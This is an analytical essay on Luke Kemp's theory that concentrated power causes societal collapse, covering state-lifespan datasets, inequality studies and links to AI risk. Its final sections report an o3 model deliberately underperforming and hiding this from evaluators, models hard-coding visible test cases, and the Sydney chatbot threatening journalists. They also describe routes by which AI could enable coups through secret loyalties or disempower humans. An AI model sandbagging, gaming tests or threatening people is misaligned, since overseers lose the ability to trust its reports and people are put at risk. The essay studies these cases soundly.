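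Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. A decade later, maternal deaths were down by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. On most measures Somalia had improved even relative to its neighbours, though school enrolment and adult literacy had got worse. Somalis who lived to see 2000 may have been better off for the fall of the dictatorship, but comparing the two dates leaves out those who died in between, including roughly 200,000 people in the famine of 1991–92.

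The Western Roman Empire is the hardest case for the claim that collapse benefits ordinary people, as Kemp acknowledges. The city of Rome shrank from about a million inhabitants to 30,000. In Britain, someone born in 360 CE could have grown up with coins, market towns and bathhouses and lived to see all three disappear, while an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected the taxes. Regions that had specialised in one product for a large market suffered most when trade failed. The evidence supports Kemp's general statement that collapse has "costs and benefits, winners and losers", but it does not support a rule that most people gained.

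### Counting states

A historian can find a collapse to illustrate almost any theory. Kemp makes this complaint about Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, where four of the five main cases were small, isolated communities. He uses quantitative data instead, drawn from Seshat, a databank of historical societies maintained by archaeologists and historians, and from his own Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset. In *Goliath's Curse*, he puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of "mega-empires", which covered more than a million square kilometres, at 155.

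*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp and an assistant built it using dates from earlier surveys of empires, Seshat, an encyclopedia and a database of modern states. To qualify, a polity had to be able to impose rules, have institutions that did not depend on one ruler's charisma, and govern territory beyond a single city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed. The dates reflect expert opinion about when a state began and ended, and experts in different fields may define an ending differently.

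This makes the dataset a poor guide to societal collapse as Kemp defines it. It includes many changes of government, because events such as Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne, can count as the end of a state. Kemp acknowledges this problem, writing that the dataset would be "far more useful" if it separated collapse from the replacement of elites. The dataset also omits several of the most famous collapses, because Kemp excluded 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, among them the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island).

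### Do states age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used these data in *The vulnerability of aging states* to test whether states become more likely to end as they age. They analysed 324 states from MOROS that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and, separately, 291 polities from Seshat, according to a BBC article by Kemp, a co-author of the study, reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025).

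Their method, survival analysis, comes from the study of deaths and mechanical failures. It estimates the chance that something that has reached a given age will end within the next year. If age made no difference, states with an average lifespan of 326 years would each have about a 1 in 326 chance of ending every year. About 54 per cent of states would then reach the age of 200, and 54 per cent of those would reach 400. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires had found that the risk did not change with age.

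Scheffer and colleagues instead found that, in both databases, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The rise remained when they left out dynasties, which often end because a family runs out of heirs. They also tried high and low estimates for disputed dates, since historians can date the end of the Byzantine Empire, for example, to 1453, 1204 or even the seventh century. According to Washington State University, where one of the researchers works, the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China.

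A state's risk of ending stops rising once it reaches 200 years, so a state that has lasted 600 years is no more likely to end next year than one that has lasted 200. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) wrongly presents two centuries as a normal lifespan. The paper's more careful conclusion is that new states have "some benefit of youth in terms of survival chances", which fades.

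Differences between strong and weak states would not explain why the risk of ending rises with a state's age. If each state had its own constant risk, the weak ones would end first and the average risk among the survivors would fall with age. The same sorting could, however, explain why the curve levels off, even if every state kept getting weaker. Gaps in the record are a greater worry, because young states will look safer than they were if databases miss many that ended early. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died may have left few traces, and it might fail Kemp's test of having institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* describes one state that failed early, the realm of the Piast dynasty, which grew through an unchecked cycle of violence and extraction and never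 became stable. The case supports what Kemp says about extraction, but it also shows that a state could weaken in less than two centuries.

More direct evidence of declining resilience comes from the Pueblo societies of the American south-west. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, searched eight centuries of yearly data on building and climate for "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small shocks. It appeared before four of five major transformations. Researchers have found the same sign among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe. Neither group lived in large territorial states, so the kind of extraction that states practise cannot alone explain why they weakened. Some societies may not weaken as they age. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the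 resilience of past human populations* finds that repeated downturns made the surviving populations more resilient, possibly because people learned from them.

### Is inequality the cause?

The 2023 study measured when each state began and ended, but not inequality, corruption, taxation or rivalry among elites. Scheffer and colleagues mention inequality as one of several "potential mechanisms", alongside environmental damage, growing complexity and extractive institutions, and in his BBC article, Kemp leaves the search for causes to later research. He has since gone much further, telling a reporter in an article on NZCity that inequality is "the master variable behind crisis and collapse". He reasons that societies often cope well with plagues and invaders at first but later weaken, largely because inequality grows. In the *New York Times*, Ed Simon credited Kemp's number-crunching with identifying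 what collapses have in common, but the 2023 study cannot do that because it contains no data on the proposed causes.

Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the idea in *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, a comparison of more than 800 past settlements. They measured inequality by differences in house size, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when a few are vastly larger than the rest. They compared how long each settlement lasted with the average for its region.

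More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer, whereas they should have ended sooner if inequality were the main cause of collapse. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that large settlements at the centre of a network were both richer and better able to draw on the surrounding countryside in hard times. They do not think that inequality itself made settlements last. They found almost no relation between inequality at a given time and how soon people later abandoned the site. Older settlements also did not tend to be more unequal, which weakens the claim that inequality builds up with age.

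Kemp could reply that a settlement can outlast a state, as the city of Rome outlived its empire. House size may also miss slaves and absentee landlords. Most sites provided data on inequality for only one point in time, so the test of whether it grows is indirect. Kemp's theory also concerns power as well as wealth, and Lawrence and colleagues cite earlier work more favourable to him, which found that cities in Mesoamerica lasted longer where government was more collective. They also name large, long-lived cities with fairly equal housing, including Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro. Even so, the best available comparison across many sites does not support the idea that wealth inequality is a general cause of collapse.

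It is hard to tell whether inequality causes an empire's decline or is a symptom of it. An empire that stops expanding loses plunder, and its rich may then take more from the poor to keep up their incomes. The end of conquest would then cause both the inequality and the weakness. Kemp also reports that Chinese emperors who extracted less tended to reign longer, but cause is hard to establish here too, because an emperor secure on his throne may need less money for soldiers.

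Some models show how Kemp's mechanism could work. In Lawson and Oak's *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (2014), factions choose between accepting the existing order and a costly rebellion. A little discontent does no harm, but political inequality can build up until the state collapses suddenly, and the danger is greatest when its leaders are at the height of their power. The modellers lacked precise historical data, so they checked how the results changed with the assumptions. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of the Old World, suggests that most states ended because they had stronger neighbours. In its standard runs, 30 per cent of states collapsed from population pressure and competition for elite positions, while growing neighbours annexed the rest. All the largest empires fell to internal crisis because they had few rivals able to conquer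 them, which would help explain why the biggest empires in Kemp's data did not last longest.

Reviewers disagree about how many causes of collapse the book proposes. *Publishers Weekly* understood Kemp to blame "out-of-control oligarchy". The political scientist John Ikenberry's 2026 review in *Foreign Affairs* lists overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership as well as inequality. The longer list fits Kemp's case histories better but is harder to test, because nearly every fallen state had at least one of these problems, as did many that survived. The ancient historian Walter Scheidel and the archaeologist Eric Cline both endorsed the book for its publisher, which shows that specialists take it seriously, though cover endorsements don't examine the argument.

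The long lives of some very unequal states remain a problem for any simple version of the theory. The Byzantine Empire lasted more than a thousand years. By one estimate, wealth inequality in the late Western Roman Empire had reached three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, yet Rome had by then been an empire for centuries. Kemp can answer that inequality makes a society more fragile but does not determine when it will collapse. Timothy Kohler, one of his co-authors on the ageing study, takes a similar view in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), calling droughts and other disasters triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

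The Ottoman Empire shows that those internal dynamics can include more than inequality. The empire was deeply unequal, and in the sixteenth century it faced repeated climatic shocks, rebellion and heavy loss of life. *Navigating polycrisis* recounts that it survived partly because it maintained its irrigation and drinking water and kept distributing resources to people in need. China's Qing dynasty had once protected its subjects similarly, with public granaries, but did not sustain the system.

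## From past collapses to AI: does concentrated power explain technological risk?

Kemp was working on the history of collapse before he criticised his own field. CSER announced his essay *Civilisational collapse has a bright past but a dark future* in 2019, two years before he and Cremer published *Democratising Risk*. *Goliath's Curse* keeps the paper's complaint that researchers list hazards and look for technical fixes, and its trust in the judgement of ordinary citizens, but adds a historical cause. In the introduction, Kemp traces the competition between companies and countries back to human psychology, and to the environmental changes that allowed that psychology to shape the world. On this view, making an AI system controllable doesn't address the underlying cause of the risk.

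The book also has a wider target than the 2021 critique, which used "techno-utopian" for the outlook of a group of philosophers. In Carrington's *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (2025), an interview for the *Guardian*, Kemp uses much the same word for what technology magnates promise. He compares the magnates with Egypt's god-pharaohs and with priests who claimed to control the weather.

### The global Goliath

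Kemp thinks today's states and companies form a single "global Goliath", because they all operate within one economic system, capitalism. He argues that this Goliath has the same three features that let the first rulers dominate their subjects. The modern examples below come from Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, a 2025 profile of Kemp in the magazine *Noema*.

| Condition for domination | Early states | The present |
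|---|---|---|
| Resources that others can see, store and steal | Grain | Data, fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser |
| Weapons that a few people can monopolise | Bronze swords and axes | Nuclear warheads, autonomous drones |
| Land that is hard to leave | Valleys enclosed by desert or sea | National borders, mass surveillance |

Some of these parallels are closer than others. A ruler who took a farmer's grain left the farmer with less to eat, but a company that copies someone's browsing history takes nothing that person needs to survive. Any power the data give the company must come from how it uses them, such as for advertising or surveillance. The parallel between bronze and nuclear weapons is much closer, since both need scarce materials and specialised skill.

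Kemp blames a small number of organisations within this system, calling them "agents of doom". They are the arms industry and the militaries it supplies, the big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. He told Carrington that these groups, not human nature, create the threats. That is hard to reconcile with the book's introduction, which puts "fundamental psychological factors" among the root causes. Kemp reconciles the two by saying that the relevant traits are unevenly spread. Most people dislike domination, but a few who are unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous start races for resources, arms and status, and hierarchies tend to promote these people.

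The number of organisations responsible varies by hazard. According to the notes for Kemp's pre-publication interview on the podcast *The Great Simplification*, the United States and Russia own about 88 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, so two governments could remove most of that danger. The same notes attribute over two thirds of global emissions to the top ten emitters, but this is weaker evidence that few are responsible, because any such list of countries includes China and India, where more than a third of humanity lives. Ordinary voters can also defend fossil fuels. In December 2018 the French government abandoned a rise in fuel tax after weeks of mass protest. Kemp can point to surveys, also listed in the notes, in which 61 per cent of people worldwide oppose lethal autonomous weapons and 80 per cent want stronger climate action, though people can want climate action and still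 object to paying for it.

AI is closer to the nuclear case. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, has politics far from Kemp's, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing.

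### AI as an accelerant

Kemp treats AI mainly as something that makes existing dangers worse. In the notes to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, he calls it "an accelerant" for arms races, surveillance and extractive economics. According to the same notes, AI need not resemble Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, to be dangerous. The topics listed for *The Great Simplification* include fossil fuel companies that use AI to extract more, and American researchers who have suggested automating the response to a nuclear attack. In both cases, AI could cause harm while following instructions. A faster nuclear response, for example, leaves officials less time to discover that a warning was false.

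He also fears a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which rulers use advanced algorithms to crush democracy and freedom. Wismayer reports that Kemp's next book is about the evolution of mass surveillance. Kemp thinks AI companies cannot be relied on to prevent this future, and finds it strange that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI while building the technology themselves. According to Wismayer, Kemp complains in Goliath's Curse that AI's architects muse about human extinction while lobbying governments against regulation.

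The introduction does mention a machine that escapes control and destroys or enslaves humanity, but lists it with threats that are "more hypothetical" than nuclear war and climate change. Ord said something similar in *The Precipice*, where he called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative of those for the major risks in the book. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, he said the case had become less speculative, though able people in the field still think it is overblown. He said developers had begun training language models with rewards as well as by having them imitate human text, and that after that the models' written reasoning often turned to how they would be graded.

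### Why a collapse would now be worse

Kemp thinks many earlier collapses were a relief, but he gives Carrington three reasons why the next one would not be. Elites fight to keep their position when a society breaks down, and they now have nuclear weapons. People depend on global infrastructure and could not easily go back to farming or foraging. The shocks are also larger, because the climatic changes that preceded past collapses were typically about 1°C in one region, whereas the world now faces about 3°C everywhere.

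The point about dependence is the best supported. Around 90 per cent of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, so most already grew food when the government fell. More than half of humanity has lived in cities since 2007 or 2008, and about two thirds of the world's food energy comes from wheat, rice and maize, which farmers grow with fertiliser and fuel from far away. Kemp calls this predicament a "rungless ladder" because societies have climbed higher while losing the lower rungs that once broke a fall.

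The claim that nobody could rebuild after a collapse has less support. Penguin describes a future collapse as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible", but in Kemp's own history new states nearly always followed the old ones, sometimes within a few generations. A modern collapse could be different if it exhausted the soil or ruined the climate, but the evidence for that has to come from agronomy and climate science. Whether people could rebuild matters for the comparison with Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity recovers.

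### From fragile societies to dangerous technologies

Kemp's route from past collapses to present technology can be set out in four steps:

1. Concentrated power made past societies fragile and helped bring them down.
2. The modern world is a larger version of those societies.
3. A few powerful and competing organisations build the technologies that could now cause a global catastrophe.
4. Spreading power would therefore reduce the danger more lastingly than making each technology safer.

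The historical record is mixed on whether inequality caused collapse. Even if it did, that would show only that concentrated power makes a society more vulnerable to hazards such as drought, which rulers did not create. Kemp's claim about AI and nuclear weapons is about who creates the hazard, and a database of when states began and ended cannot test it. The history of arms races, from bronze to the hydrogen bomb, is better evidence because rivals did build weapons out of fear of each other.

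Scale is another difficulty. Past collapses were regional, and no society had technology that could end the species. Kemp considers the Late Bronze Age the closest precedent, because the empires and kingdoms around the Mediterranean traded heavily with one another and broke down within about a century. This is a useful example of failure spreading through a network, but it is a single case, and people elsewhere in the world carried on unaware of it.

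Smaje (2026), in *Remember David*, credits Kemp with seeing that societal collapses are now much rarer while the risk of a cataclysmic global one is growing. Both can be true because states and lenders rescue failing neighbours, which prevents individual collapses but makes societies more dependent on one another. But the rarity of collapses is just as consistent with a safer world, and only a global catastrophe could clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

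A common cause also need not be the best place to intervene. Ord estimates total existential risk at roughly 16.7 per cent, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points. A technical advance that halved the risk from AI would remove 5 points. Political reform would have to cut every risk in his table by about 30 per cent to match that. It might, but we can't tell from the history of collapse whether the cut would be 3 per cent or 60. Each reduction would also have to be multiplied by the chance that the reform or technical advance succeeds, and Kemp told Carrington that he thinks humanity is unlikely to escape.

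Kemp has a good reply to this arithmetic. The list of hazards has kept growing since 1950. A method of controlling AI would not protect us from whatever the same competitors build next, and Ord himself puts the risk from unforeseen dangers of human origin at one in 30. So political reform could be worth more than we would estimate from the present table, even if it reduced each listed risk by less than a technical fix would.

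Kemp's argument depends on both concentrated power and competition, but these are different problems, and reducing one can worsen the other. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the arms race accelerated once it had a rival. If a government broke the largest AI company into ten equal ones, it would spread power but might also add nine competitors to the race. If it instead merged all its AI companies, it would end the domestic race but make a Silicon Goliath easier to build. Kemp proposes putting powerful organisations under democratic control, which avoids this dilemma in principle. But those organisations would still have to stop racing, which depends partly on what their rivals abroad do.

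### Would citizens choose more safely?

Kemp makes several proposals, so the headline of a 2026 review of his book on the website Resilience is unfair in claiming that he "offers no way forward". He wants assemblies and juries of randomly chosen citizens to make major decisions after hearing from experts, and digital tools to allow direct democracy on a large scale. He would cap personal wealth at $10 million so that the rich could not buy the results, and make states and companies pay for the damage they cause. He also favours regulating AI and nuclear weapons and curbing surveillance. He says individuals should refuse to work for big technology companies, arms manufacturers or the fossil fuel industry.

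His favourite illustration is Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Kemp imagines 100 Americans, chosen by lottery, deciding whether to go ahead, and told Wismayer that they would "almost certainly" have refused. But a Gallup poll that August suggests otherwise, since 85 per cent of Americans approved of having dropped the bombs on Japanese cities. Those people had not heard the arguments a jury would hear, and they knew that the test had not ignited the atmosphere. Still, a jury in July would have known that the country was at war, and the physicists could have told it that they had calculated ignition to be extremely unlikely.

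Kemp is more convincing about the oil companies than about arms races. He asks Carrington whether a citizens' jury would have let them spread disinformation and bury what they had learned about the harm from their products. That is hard to imagine, because the jurors would bear the harm without sharing the profits. In an arms race, jurors share their government's fear of the enemy, so they may well make the same choice as their government.

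Some evidence suggests that more inclusive societies cope better with disasters. Kemp has drawn on the archaeologist Peter Peregrine's work on a cold period in late antiquity to support this. But that finding concerns vulnerability and response, and it may not apply to decisions about what to invent. Equal societies can also misjudge an experiment or trust a faulty calculation. Kemp's account of early states raises another problem for his remedy, because large, well-armed hierarchies displaced less productive neighbours. A country that shared power more equally and gave up dangerous research would want an agreement that bound its rivals, a problem Kemp studied in his doctorate.

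The wealth cap would affect only some of the "agents of doom". It would reduce the personal influence of technology founders, but it would not affect governments' nuclear arsenals or the computers owned by a company with millions of small shareholders.

### A model that deceives, whoever owns it

Changing who owns an AI system does not remove goals its makers did not intend. Ord describes a small example in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory working with OpenAI, tested the company's o3 model and read the reasoning that users do not normally see. In some tests, the model had learned that a high score would prevent its release by showing that it had abilities that could be dangerous. It deliberately did badly and wrote in its reasoning that it had to hide this from its examiners. Ord also mentions models that cheat at programming. When they can see the three cases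 that will be used to test their program, they write a program that passes those three cases and does nothing else.

If a citizens' assembly had owned o3 and run the same test, it would presumably have seen the same behaviour. Preventing that behaviour requires finding out why training produces models that pursue a high score instead of completing the task as intended, and Kemp calls this kind of technical work short-termist. A remedy is also hard to verify, because o3's reasoning often included suspicions that it was being assessed, and a model like it may behave differently when it concludes that nobody is checking.

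Still, before the test, ownership and competition did much to determine whether a company trained such a model at all, how much time it spent on safeguards and how early others could use it. Another case in Ord's interview supports Kemp's argument better than many of Kemp's own. Microsoft received an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished the model's safety training, added some weaker training of its own, and released it as a chatbot. The chatbot, known inside the company as Sydney, looked up journalists who had criticised it and threatened them. Ord is angry at Microsoft, which he says tried to present the launch as a great success. The threats came from a technical failure, and they reached the public because Microsoft decided to release the chatbot.

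### Concentrated power within existential risk studies

Few existential risk researchers have published responses to *Goliath's Curse*, and most of the published criticism comes from reviewers outside the field. But several researchers were already working on AI and power, independently of Kemp, before the book appeared. Ord's interview covers power grabs by people using AI and the loss of human economic influence, as well as misaligned machines.

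In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The report identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal only to the people at the top, secret loyalties that a developer builds into a system, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Because obedient AI makes such a coup easier, a laboratory could solve misalignment completely and still give its leaders the means to take over. Kemp is therefore right that controllable systems are not enough.

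*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process. Governments and companies have served people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, consumers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose the incentive to look after human interests, and those that keep people in charge for sentimental reasons fall behind their competitors. This closely fits Kemp's history, in which early rulers needed farmers, and farmers had leverage because they could revolt or leave. Replacing people with machines would remove that leverage. But removing narcissists from office would not stop this process, because it can happen even if every manager and minister acts reasonably, and the elites may eventually lose control along with everybody else.

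Smaje makes a related criticism of the historical chapters. He shares much of Kemp's suspicion of states, but thinks Kemp relies too heavily on rational political calculation and treats kings as little more than bandits who take what others produce. The phrase "agents of doom" reflects the same habit. It is a fairly good description of an executive who hides evidence of harm, but is less helpful for understanding a race that most participants would prefer to slow down, as the 2026 appeals from inside the AI industry suggest.

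Researchers who worry about hazards and those who worry about power can therefore agree on many measures, including outside inspection of AI companies and limits on automated weapons. They disagree over who should hold the most capable systems. A single, closely guarded national project might ease the pressure on domestic companies to race and make a dangerous model easier to supervise, but it would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Publishing the best models for anyone to run would instead spread that power widely, including to people who want help making a pathogen.
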